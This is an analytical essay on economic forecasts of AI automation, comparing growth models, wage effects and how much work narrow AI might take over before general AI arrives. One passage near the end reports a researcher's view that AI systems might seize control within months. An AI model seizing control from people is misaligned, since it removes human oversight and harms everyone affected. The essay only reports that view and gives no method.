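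Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 American occupations. They asked 3,778 workers and other experts how accurately each task must be done, and used a language model to split the tasks into steps. For firms acting alone, automation made economic sense for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and most of the saving came from partial automation. The share rose sharply when one provider served every firm in the economy. The 11% figure is therefore a poor estimate for language models, because companies already sell them to firms across the economy.

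Prices matter as much as scale. EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026) reports that an October McKinsey analysis valued the cost-effective use of AI on selected tasks at $2.52 trillion a year worldwide. Raising the assumed cost of AI by 30% cut this value by 34%, to $1.67 trillion. Lower prices should increase it, and prices could fall a long way over forty years.

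This is a reason to doubt Li and colleagues' conclusion that partial automation is often the long-run outcome rather than a stage on the way to full automation. They are right that the last part of a task costs the most to automate at any given time. In the photograph example, though, each eightfold fall in the cost of software would halve the work left to people. People would always do some of the task, but by the 2060s they might spend very little time on it.

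With partial automation, any projected share also depends on what counts as an automated task. If machines did 80% of the work in every task in 2065, the share would be zero if only fully automated tasks counted, 100% if partly automated tasks counted too, and 80% if measured by hours.

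## Does automation speed itself up, or do the remaining tasks hold it back?

Machines take over some of the work of research, and research produces better machines, so automation can speed itself up. But an economy also needs the tasks that machines can't yet do, and these can hold back growth however good the machines become. Jones and Tonetti built both effects into a growth model and ran it forward. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people keep some tasks for good. (An infinite income is a mathematical result. In practice, a shortage of land, energy or something else outside the model would stop it.)

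### How one slow task limits the rest

In the model, each task goes to whichever does it more cheaply, a machine or a worker. Total output depends on the amounts of all the tasks together:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of the first two tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. The equation is easiest to follow when σ is 0.5, because it then becomes

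1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …

Suppose a restaurant has two tasks, cooking and serving, and does ten units of each. Then 1/Y is 1/10 + 1/10, or 0.2, so output is 5. If a machine doubles the cooking, output rises to 6.7. However much the machine cooks, output can't exceed 10, because the waiters still serve only ten units. Any σ below one produces a ceiling like this.

Economists call tasks that hold back the whole process weak links. Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, a version of this idea, is named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies similar reasoning to AI and argues that essential tasks that are hard to improve may limit growth more than the tasks we do well.

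The tasks that people still do seem to have limited the gains from computers. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

### What infinite productivity would add

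The same equation shows how much an economy would gain if machines became infinitely good at some of its tasks. In a competitive economy, a group of tasks with a share s of total costs also accounts for a share s of the sum inside the brackets. When the amount of those tasks becomes infinite, their part of the sum disappears and 1 − s of it remains. Output is that sum raised to a negative power, so it grows by a factor of

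(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

In the restaurant, cooking is half the cost and σ is 0.5, so the factor is 2, which matches the rise from 5 to 10. The table applies the formula to larger cases.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Gain if σ = 0.2 | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| A third of GDP | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
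| Half of GDP | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

The middle row is Jones and Tonetti's estimate for cognitive work. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that pays for tasks someone could do remotely on a computer. They give the gain as 18% in their text, slightly below the correct 19%. Their chart is marked 14%, which is the result for an elasticity of 0.25. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) also reports a gain of 19%, from a later essay by Jones, but for cognitive labour that makes up half of all economic inputs. That fits the formula with an elasticity of 0.2.

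These gains are small partly because the formula holds the amount of every other task fixed, as if the office workers whose tasks are automated stopped working. If they moved into the remaining human tasks and doubled the amount of that work, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be 48% instead of 19%. Investing in more machines for the other tasks would raise the gain further. The formula describes the first effects of automating office work fairly well, but it understates the long-run gain.

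### Jones and Tonetti's two simulations

In the simulations, the set of automated tasks can grow. New ideas make machines much better at their tasks and people slightly better at theirs, so firms hand more tasks to machines. A fixed share of output pays for research, so as output rises, research funding grows and produces more ideas.

Two features of the model slow this loop. Ideas get harder to find, so research spending has to grow three times as fast as the stock of ideas to keep that stock growing steadily. A firm also gains nothing at first from automating a task, because the machine and the worker cost the same when it switches. It gains later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have.

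Jones and Tonetti ran the model once with the rate of improvement they had estimated for private business and once with the rate for the computer industry.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 percentage points a year | 9.5 percentage points a year |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
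| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income compared with steady growth | 13% higher in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks stay human |

They do not report the share of tasks machines would perform in future years, but their equations imply it. When capital's share of income is steady, growth in income per person equals the rate at which people improve, plus other productivity growth, plus x/(1 − σ), where x is the automation rate. In the first simulation, people improve by about 0.5% a year, while other productivity growth starts at −0.6% and slowly rises to zero. Growth of 2.0% at the start therefore implies an automation rate of about 1.5%, and growth of 2.5% in 2075 implies a rate of at most 1.8%.

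In the first simulation, automation speeds up but stays close to its historical rate of 1.7% a year. Machines would do about 90% of all tasks in 2065 and 92% in 2075, almost the same as if the past pace had continued. In the second simulation, growth of nearly 10% in 2040 implies an automation rate of 6% to 7% a year, about four times the historical rate.

The computer-industry simulation looks too fast in its first few years. It starts in about 2020 with income per person growing by 4.2% a year, well above actual American growth since then. It is more useful for showing what could happen if, at some later date, machines in general began to improve as quickly as it assumes.

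The results have also changed between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the gain in income by 2060 at 19%, compared with 13% in March. Jones's May slides show a gain of 15% at the corresponding point. They also show growth reaching 13% a year in the second, faster simulation, compared with nearly 10% in the March version. In the slow simulation, the terms that affect the automated share have changed little, but the exact year in which income becomes infinite in the fast simulation is not reliable.

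### How close the slow path is to an explosion

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how strongly automation feeds back into itself. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number, Φ, which is roughly

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + x/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

If the human share shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, growth accelerates without limit when Φ is above one. When Φ is below one, growth in income per person eventually settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. Jones and Tonetti get a Φ of 2.06 for the computer industry and 0.95 for private business. With population growth of 1% a year, the private business figure implies that income per person eventually grows 19% a year, but the economy has barely begun to approach that rate by 2075.

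A result so close to one is sensitive to the assumptions behind it. If the true automation rate were half of Jones and Tonetti's estimate, which the productivity figures would allow, Φ would be about 0.57 and long-run growth only 1.3% a year. With the same halved rate, growth would be about 3.4% if people's own improvement accounted for the growth no longer credited to automation. If Φ is below one and the population stops growing, as it could over such long periods, the formula gives long-run growth of zero.

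None of this changes the projected share for the 2060s much, because the feedback has had little time to build up on the private-business path.

### Why a permanent 3% makes no difference for decades

Jones and Tonetti ran each simulation with different assumptions about the last few tasks. In one version, machines eventually do every task. In another, people keep 3% of tasks forever. In a third, the share of tasks people do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. On the private-business path, these versions are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

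People would still do about 10% of all tasks in 2065. In every version, machines would later take over most of the tasks holding back output at that point. At a decline of 1.7% a year, the human share would not fall from 19% to 3% until about 2132.

Income could also grow a great deal even if 3% of tasks were never automated. If machines became infinitely productive at everything else, the whole workforce could concentrate on those last tasks. Income per person would then be about 18 times its present level under Jones and Tonetti's equations, even if people never got better at their work. Reaching that level at 2.5% growth a year would take more than a century. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year by judgement.

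On the computer-industry path, machines reach the last tasks within a few decades, so the versions' projections diverge before 2060. Whether a robot will ever be able to comfort a confused dementia patient therefore matters a lot to a fast forecast but hardly at all to a slow one.

### Is there a hardest human task?

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) argue that the result depends on how difficult human tasks can be. They divide work into tasks such as recalling an economic theory or recognising the expression on a student's face, which are much smaller than the tasks in O\*NET. They rank these small tasks by how much computing a machine would need to do them.

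Korinek and Suh's model ranks human tasks by difficulty and assumes that the maximum difficulty machines can handle grows exponentially, as computing power has. If human tasks have no upper limit of difficulty, people always have something left to do. Under the distribution of tasks the model uses for this case, machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year. If there is a hardest human task, machines can do every human task from the date they reach it.

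Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Hardest human task? | Tasks left to people | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No | Fall by 1% a year | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Yes | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Yes | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | No | Fall quickly, then slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

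In the business-as-usual scenario, machines begin with 61% of tasks. If the scenario starts in 2024, they would do 74% of tasks in 2065 and 76% in 2075. They would have taken over 34% of the work people did at the start by 2065, and 40% by 2075. That is slower than Jones and Tonetti's historical rate. The dates in the two AGI scenarios are assumptions, taken from an estimate that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023.

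The argument for an upper limit is that the human brain is finite, so any task a person can do takes a finite amount of computing. This is hard to dispute as a claim about what machines could eventually do, but a society may still reserve some tasks for people, such as those of priests and judges. Korinek and Suh note that such tasks have the same effect as tasks too difficult to automate.

For the 2060s, how far away the limit is matters more than whether it exists. One version of Jones and Tonetti's private-business simulation also ends in full automation, but not until long after 2075. Erdil's comparison of the brain with a single AI chip suggests the limit could be much closer if developers find algorithms as good as the brain's.

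### Wages as the share nears 100%

In Korinek and Suh's model, automation raises wages at first because machines take over some tasks and workers can concentrate on the rest. Later, so many workers crowd into the few remaining tasks that another worker adds little to output.

One of their examples has ten units of machinery per worker and an elasticity of 0.2. Each unit can do as much of an automated task as a person can. The table shows output and wages as automation advances, with both set to 1 when people do everything.

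| Automated share | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% and above | 11.0 | 1.0 |

Wages peak when machines do about 82% of tasks, then fall by 85% before machines do 91%. From then on a worker earns only what a unit of machinery earns. The economy produces eleven times as much as it did at the start, but ten elevenths of the income goes to the owners of machines.

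With more machinery, the fall in wages would come later. With 100 units per worker, wages would not sink to the level of machines until 99% of tasks were automated. Wages therefore depend on whether investment, which gives each worker more machinery, keeps up with automation, which pushes people into fewer tasks. In Korinek and Suh's main calibration, when tasks have no upper limit of difficulty, wages keep rising in the long run unless machines take over more than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. Wages rise fastest when machines take over 9% a year.

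The historical rate of 1.7% and most of the survey forecasts are far below that threshold, although the 2023 survey's date for HLMI can imply a rate slightly above it. The threshold is only illustrative, because Korinek and Suh assume machines productive enough for a fully automated economy to grow by 18% a year. If machines automate every task, wages collapse no matter how much people invest.

Scarce resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. After 25 years workers earn no more than machines do, although only people can still do some tasks. Automating research has the opposite effect, because faster technical progress raises wages along with the returns to everything else. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed models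 of this kind, conclude that wages could rise or fall, since output would grow explosively while labour's share of it fell sharply.

Whether people keep the last few per cent of tasks can thus determine who receives the income. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, capital's share of income rises to 100% if machines take over every task. If people permanently keep 3% of tasks, capital's share falls to zero, because the machines' work becomes so abundant that it costs almost nothing and nearly all income goes to the people doing the remaining tasks. Workers could therefore be better off than ever in an economy that is 97% automated, but full automation could leave them dependent on owning machines or on redistribution.

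### Can AI get around the weak links?

Critics object that the model has a fixed list of tasks, even though people keep inventing new kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti reply that new tasks would not necessarily help, because when every task is essential, each new one can also hold output back. They also tried a version in which new goods require new tasks, and it made many of the same predictions.

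Korinek and Suh instead reply that new jobs mostly recombine old tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what output you want, writing instructions, reading the result and judging whether to try again. People did all of those things before there were language models. This is a reasonable defence of using a fixed list of tasks, but it weakens the case that new jobs will protect workers, because if machines have already mastered the component tasks, they can do the new job as soon as it appears.

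The elasticity of 0.3 is also disputed. It comes from studies of how easily firms have replaced labour with capital in the past. One review of that research puts the average at 0.3, and more recent papers find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these numbers are upper bounds for σ, because firms can also replace labour by automating additional tasks, which σ does not measure.

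Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts that numbers fitted to past decades will still hold once AI arrives. *AI and Scale* (2026), a study of computer vision, offers some evidence that they change. In its model, the elasticity between labour and AI falls from above one to below one, and automation reaches firms with 60% of employment by 2035. This elasticity describes how easily AI replaces workers, whereas σ describes how easily one task makes up for another. We would also expect a fall to below one if there are weak links, because AI replaces workers easily at first and then reaches tasks where it can't.

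Coey also objects that the model assumes new ideas improve machines at all tasks at once. In practice, firms have strong reasons to direct research at whichever task is holding them back. Firms had the same reasons in the past, though, so the historical rate of automation already reflects their efforts. The objection would change the projection only if AI made such research more effective than it used to be. Coey thinks this is plausible because AI could help scientists search and combine earlier work.

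A more serious gap is that the model has only one kind of idea. Better AI speeds up research only by raising output, a fixed share of which pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti's equations cannot represent AI that directly improves AI, which would be a much shorter feedback loop. They also do not treat AI systems as a separate workforce that companies can expand at will. Coey suggests adding one, since the slow growth of human labour is the main drag on growth in the model. Such a workforce would remove that drag only from the tasks it can do. If AI could do office work but not physical work, the economy would still run into the limits shown in the table of infinite productivity, though the AI workforce might also find ways to automate the physical tasks sooner. Coey has not built a model with these changes and admits that doing so is much harder than suggesting them.

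Bayesian Investor accepts the logic of weak links but doubts that people will be the weak links for much longer. With robots doing general labour from about 2030, he expects the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. He thinks the remaining limits will be things like the supply of energy. If he is right, the elasticity would still affect how fast the economy grew but would have very little bearing on how much work people did, because machines could be doing nearly everything even while a shortage of energy limited growth.

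Conversely, on Jones and Tonetti's private-business path, machines take over about half of today's human tasks by 2065, while income in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. A forecast of modest growth, such as the 2.5% a year that economists expect for 2050, is therefore compatible with extensive automation.

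## How much of this automation would come before general AI?

Narrow AI can take over half of today's human work by the 2060s only if general AI does not arrive first. No published forecast appears to give the share of work that narrow AI would take over before general AI arrives, but comparing how soon each might happen gives a rough estimate.

Suppose that narrow AI takes over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, and that general AI has the same chance h of arriving in any year. Each task stays with people until narrow AI takes it over or general AI arrives. At any moment, the odds that narrow AI will get to it first are x to h. The expected share of today's human work that narrow AI takes over before general AI arrives is therefore

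x/(x + h)

Forecasters usually give the date by which they think general AI has a 50% chance of arriving. If that date is M years away, h is (ln 2)/M, or about 0.693/M. For a date of 2047, M is 21 years from 2026, so h is 3.3% a year. At the historical automation rate of 1.7%, the share is 1.7/(1.7 + 3.3), or 34%.

| Even odds of general AI by | Yearly chance of arrival | Share automated first at 0.85% a year | At 1.7% a year | At 6.9% a year |
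|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 17.3% | 5% | 9% | 28% |
| 2047 | 3.3% | 20% | 34% | 68% |
| 2067 | 1.7% | 33% | 50% | 80% |
| 2150 | 0.6% | 60% | 75% | 93% |

The lowest rate is half the historical one. The highest is the rate implied by McKinsey's projection of September 2026.

Each figure is an average over very different outcomes. With an even-odds date of 2047 and automation at 1.7% a year, general AI has a one-in-four chance of arriving before 2035, when narrow AI would have taken over less than 14% of the tasks. It has the same chance of arriving after 2068, when narrow AI would have taken over more than 51%.

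Narrow AI's expected share t years from now is x/(x + h) multiplied by 1 − e^(−(x + h)t). At the historical rate, machines would automate 48% of 2026's human tasks by 2065 if general AI never arrived. Narrow AI's expected share by 2065 is 44% if general AI has even odds of arriving by 2150, 29% if the even-odds date is 2047, and 9% if it is 2030.

### Where the formula could mislead

The chance of general AI arriving may vary from year to year. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson says that a constant chance makes sense only if general AI could arrive in a single leap. In that case, even an average wait of two centuries would mean a 1-in-200 chance of arrival next year. If progress instead takes many small steps and researchers are at most halfway, arrival within five years is much less likely than a constant chance implies.

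In the extreme case, general AI arrives exactly on its even-odds date, and narrow AI automates 1 − e^(−xM) of the tasks before then. At the historical rate, that share is 7% if the date is 2030, 30% if it is 2047 and 88% if it is 2150. Hanson's date is 2150, so under his view of how progress happens, narrow AI's share rises from 75% to 88%.

The formula also treats the two rates as independent, which is doubtful because cheaper computing, better algorithms and more investment speed up both. Suppose automation proceeds at either 1% or 10% a year, and the even-odds date for general AI is either 2150 or 2030. If the rates are independent, all four combinations are equally likely, and narrow AI's share ranges from 5% to 95%. If fast automation always goes with early general AI, only two combinations remain, with shares of 37% and 64%. The average is about 50% either way, but the extreme outcomes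 disappear. If a boom in AI doubles both rates, the share doesn't change.

The formula excludes anything narrow AI automates after general AI arrives, but firms would need time to put general AI to use. If they kept adopting only narrow AI for another ten years, its share would rise from 9% to 23% if general AI has an even chance of arriving by 2030, and from 34% to 44% if that date is 2047.

### The case for decades of narrow automation

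Hanson thinks intelligence depends on having many tools, none of them fully general, and that most innovation consists of small improvements. He points out that in every academic field the most cited papers account for a fairly small fraction of all citations. The best locomotives have also improved mostly in small jumps since about 1800. If AI develops the same way, machines should take over one kind of work after another for a long time before they can do nearly all of it.

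Hanson draws a similar conclusion from the price of computers. In a Reason review of a book by the futurist Martin Ford, he notes that this price had fallen dramatically for seventy years while machines displaced workers at a fairly steady rate. If many jobs required about the same amount of computing, they would all have been automated at once when computers became cheap enough. He infers that jobs differ greatly in how much computing it takes to automate them. The flat automation ratings that he and Scholl found for 1999 to 2019 are consistent with this.

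Hanson bases his date of 2150 partly on what the world pays for different kinds of work. He observes that people's work earns by far the most, followed by machines, computers and AI, with a large gap between each, and that AI's share has risen very slowly. He is "pretty sure" that human-level AI will not arrive within thirty years. In *This Time Isn't Different*, he describes a centuries-old pattern in which, every few decades, people expect machines to put everyone out of work and are wrong each time. He does not estimate in any of these places how much work machines will have taken over before human-level AI arrives.

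Another of Hanson's arguments allows a rough calculation of that share. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he assumes that innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, which will shrink once population falls. If the economy grows for another thirty years and then declines, the innovation still to come equals

30 + D × log₂(1 + H/D)

years' worth at the past pace, where D is the time the economy has taken to double and H is the time it will take to halve. With D at about 24 years, the total is 58 years' worth if the economy halves every 30 years, 73 if it halves every 60 and 92 if it halves every 120. Hanson thinks it will be hard to reach human-level AI before this runs out. If each year's worth of innovation automates 1.7% of the remaining tasks, machines would take over between 63% and 79% of today's human work before progress nearly stopped. General AI might then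 be centuries away. The result depends on the assumption that fewer people means less innovation, which wouldn't hold if narrow AI took over much of the work of research.

Hanson's evidence about small steps is also weaker than it looks, because citations measure how academics share credit, not how many tasks a discovery makes possible. Many small improvements in language models gave machines an ability that a quarter of working time requires, years earlier than McKinsey had expected. In the 2019 interview, Hanson said he would be very surprised to find a researcher with broad experience of AI who thought human-level AI was almost here, but by late 2026 that opinion was no longer rare.

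The engineer Eric Drexler also expected specialised systems to come first. In a 2019 report he argued that AI would develop as a growing collection of services, each built for a limited purpose such as translating documents or designing circuits. Some services would help to develop others, and together they could eventually do almost anything without any one system having to be general. Companies would have good reason to build AI this way, because a customer who wants a circuit designed doesn't need a system that can also translate documents. The argument is weaker if one general model is cheaper to develop than many specialised ones.

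### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to change the economy slowly, no matter how quickly laboratories improve it. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on their work, describes the four stages they distinguish: researchers invent a new method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Developers also need to learn from each round of use before they can make the next improvements.

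Waymo's self-driving cars have taken about two decades to develop because they have to learn from real streets. By comparison, AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, needed about three hours to surpass every human player. Real conditions have also held back medical automation. A program from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in actual hospitals.

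People can also adopt a technology quickly but use it little. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

In his slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will come "over decades". He and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their work deciding what AI should do and checking the results. They think firms will keep people in these roles because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

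Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't settle how much work narrow AI would automate before general AI arrives, because slow diffusion delays narrow AI too. Slow diffusion favours narrow AI only if general AI has to wait for lessons from real use, as they believe. If laboratories could develop general AI without those lessons, slow diffusion would mean that narrow AI had automated less work by the time general AI arrived. Narrow AI is also likely to automate more if they are right about supervision, since firms could then automate most existing tasks while people kept their jobs and took on new tasks.

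### The case for general AI first

Automating work piece by piece is expensive because a firm has to find each suitable task, buy or build a product for it and reorganise the work around that product. The Carnegie Endowment reports that some researchers expect AI systems to work as "drop-in remote workers" that could take on a whole computer-based job. Such systems would make much piecemeal automation of office work unnecessary.

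The prospect of general AI could slow narrow automation before it arrives. A machine that takes eight years to pay for itself is worth buying if nothing better will replace it for decades. But if general AI has a constant yearly chance of arriving and even odds of arriving by 2030, the average wait is less than six years, so a firm may prefer not to buy the machine. This applies only to technology that general AI would make obsolete, which probably includes invoice software but not tractors.

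The case also rests on the possibility that AI will automate AI research before most other jobs. A company that could run thousands of automated AI researchers might develop general AI while most offices and building sites still worked much as before.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects general AI to arrive very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on November 10 that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

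Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR thought AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They then used several methods to forecast when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

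| Method | Superhuman AI researcher expected |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to paths that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in AI's research judgement | July to September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods leave out further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research. But staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The methods also share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than if they were independent.

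The forecast had changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates were only slightly earlier than before. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

If the chance of general AI before 2028 is 35–65% and the yearly chance stays constant, narrow AI would take over only 2% to 4% of today's human work before general AI arrives, assuming automation continues at its historical rate. This counts AI that can do all white-collar work as general AI, although physical work might take longer. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, even though Lifland and colleagues themselves urge companies to slow it. During a ten-year pause in developing more capable AI, firms could keep adopting the technology they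 already had, so narrow AI could take over another 16% of the remaining tasks at the historical rate.

Erdil doubts that AI research can be automated so far ahead of other work. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *How Close Are We to AGI?*, he says an AI that could do all of that research could probably also do much of the other work people do remotely. He also suspects that rapid progress in algorithms has depended on rapid growth in computing power for experiments. If so, a huge number of AIs doing research would soon run short of computing power. On this view, office work and AI research would be automated at around the same time, and more slowly than the AI Futures Project expects.

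### How soon other forecasters expect it

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* follows 15 people and groups who have repeatedly forecast when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, and several then moved them later during 2025. Everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. FutureSearch had to loosen its definition to include some forecasters, so the directions of change are more reliable than comparisons between individual dates.

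An August episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, attributes the latest change in timelines to evidence that AI was accelerating. AI systems had begun to complete software tasks that take a professional a full day, and Anthropic's revenue was growing extremely fast. The episode also gives four reasons why general AI could still be a long way off.

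Others revised their views in November because of METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems might seize control within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz adds that many sceptics remain.

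If Patel's date is the one by which general AI has a 50% chance of arriving, then at the historical rate narrow AI would automate about 9% of today's human work before that date. With the date from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the share is 34%. These forecasts imply that general AI would do most of the remaining automation, unless narrow automation becomes several times faster than it has been.

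### A further slice of tasks for every increase in computing

A third possibility lies between these two cases. AI could automate more tasks as developers use more computing power, until it can do all of them. General AI would then be the end of a gradual process, though that process could take anywhere from months to decades.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. A task counts as automatable if automating it would be profitable, organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it, and there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it.

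Davidson measures progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers provide twice as much effective compute. For the largest training run, it equals

quality of algorithms × computing per dollar × dollars spent

His best guess is that training an AI that can do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as much effective compute as training one that can do 20% of them. He considers anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible.

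Human investment alone would increase effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, closing the gap in eight years. Davidson then added other influences in turn:

| What the estimate includes | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Human investment alone | 8 |
| Bottlenecks and other complications | 12 |
| AI's own contribution to research and the economy | 5 |
| Uncertainty about the inputs, including a smaller median gap | 4 |
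| The chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work | 3 |

The final median is about three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5 years. The median date for AI that can do all cognitive work is 2043. With that date and the historical rate, the race formula would give narrow AI a 29% share of today's human work.

These transitions are far faster than past automation. If "all" means 99% of tasks, going from 20% to 99% in 12.5 years would mean that AI becomes able to do 35% of the remaining tasks each year, about twenty times the historical rate. But Davidson's figures describe what organisations could readily automate, and his model ignores delays in putting AI to use. In his median case, if firms take more than three years to adopt AI for a task, they will have automated less than 20% of cognitive work when AI first becomes able to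 do all of it.

Epoch AI developed a later model, *GATE* (2025), partly to improve on Davidson's. His model uses fixed rules for how much society invests, whereas in GATE an imaginary planner chooses investment to maximize people's consumption over time. Spending on chips and research produces more effective compute, which automates more tasks. The resulting growth pays for more chips and research.

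In its simplest form, the share of tasks that AI can automate is

log₁₀(C/S) / G

where C is the effective compute of the largest AI system, S is the amount at which automation begins and G is the number of orders of magnitude between that point and full automation. If G is five, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 20% of tasks. If G is ten, each automates another 10%. The share is zero below S and cannot rise above 100%.

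Automation accelerates on this path, unlike under a constant automation rate. When G is five, the first tenfold increase automates a fifth of the tasks people do. The fourth automates half of those still left, and the fifth automates the rest. A forecast based on the early years would badly underestimate automation in the later ones.

GATE's standard setting requires 10³⁶ operations of effective compute for full automation. Erdil said in the 2025 interview that with this setting, AI automates every task within ten to fifteen years, and large economic effects begin after three or four. He warned that GATE is meant to show what a set of assumptions implies, not to predict the future. Those implications can surprise people who have considered each assumption only by itself.

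The result depends heavily on progress in algorithms. The GATE paper cites work by Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs larger than 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations. To reach 10³⁶ of effective compute, algorithms would then have to become 100,000 to 100 million times more efficient. If they improved threefold a year, which Erdil describes as a common estimate for language models, that would take about 10 to 17 years. He isn't sure that progress on language models brings general AI closer at the same pace. He notes that nobody would have counted the improvements in chess programs during the 1990s as progress toward general AI.

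GATE also leaves out several things that could slow automation, including the difference between physical and cognitive tasks, shortages of training data and the creation of new tasks. Its planner uses AI wherever it pays, without spending years reorganising as real firms do.

How much of the automation comes before general AI therefore depends largely on how long AI takes to become able to do every task, compared with how long firms take to adopt it. Suppose the share of tasks AI can do grows steadily from none to all, and firms automate each task a fixed number of years after AI becomes able to do it. The table shows the share of tasks firms would have automated when AI first became able to do all of them.

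| Years from no tasks to all of them | Automated if adoption takes 2 years | If it takes 5 years | If it takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 20 | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 40 | 95% | 88% | 75% |

This calculation does not use the date when general AI arrives. A short transition to general AI that began in 2060 would leave as little time for narrow automation as one that began in 2027, although older kinds of machines might automate some work in the meantime.

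### When one model does many kinds of work

A language model that translates letters, writes software and drafts contracts still counts as narrow AI if general AI must be able to do nearly everything people do, though it is hardly narrow in the ordinary sense. As the model improves, it may become general AI by that definition without any obvious change in kind.

Under Davidson's definition, AI that performs all cognitive tasks can be either one general system or many narrow ones working together, and he thinks his model fits the second interpretation better. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* similarly interprets Narayanan as expecting current systems to develop continuously into something very like general AI over the next few decades.

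If AI improves continuously, the amount of automation that comes before general AI depends on how general AI is defined. In the example where AI's abilities grow steadily for twenty years and adoption takes five, if general AI must be able to do 99% of tasks, firms will have automated 74% of them when it arrives. If 90% is enough, the figure is 65%. A definition that covers only cognitive tasks lowers it to 25%, assuming those tasks make up half of all work and AI masters them before any physical ones.

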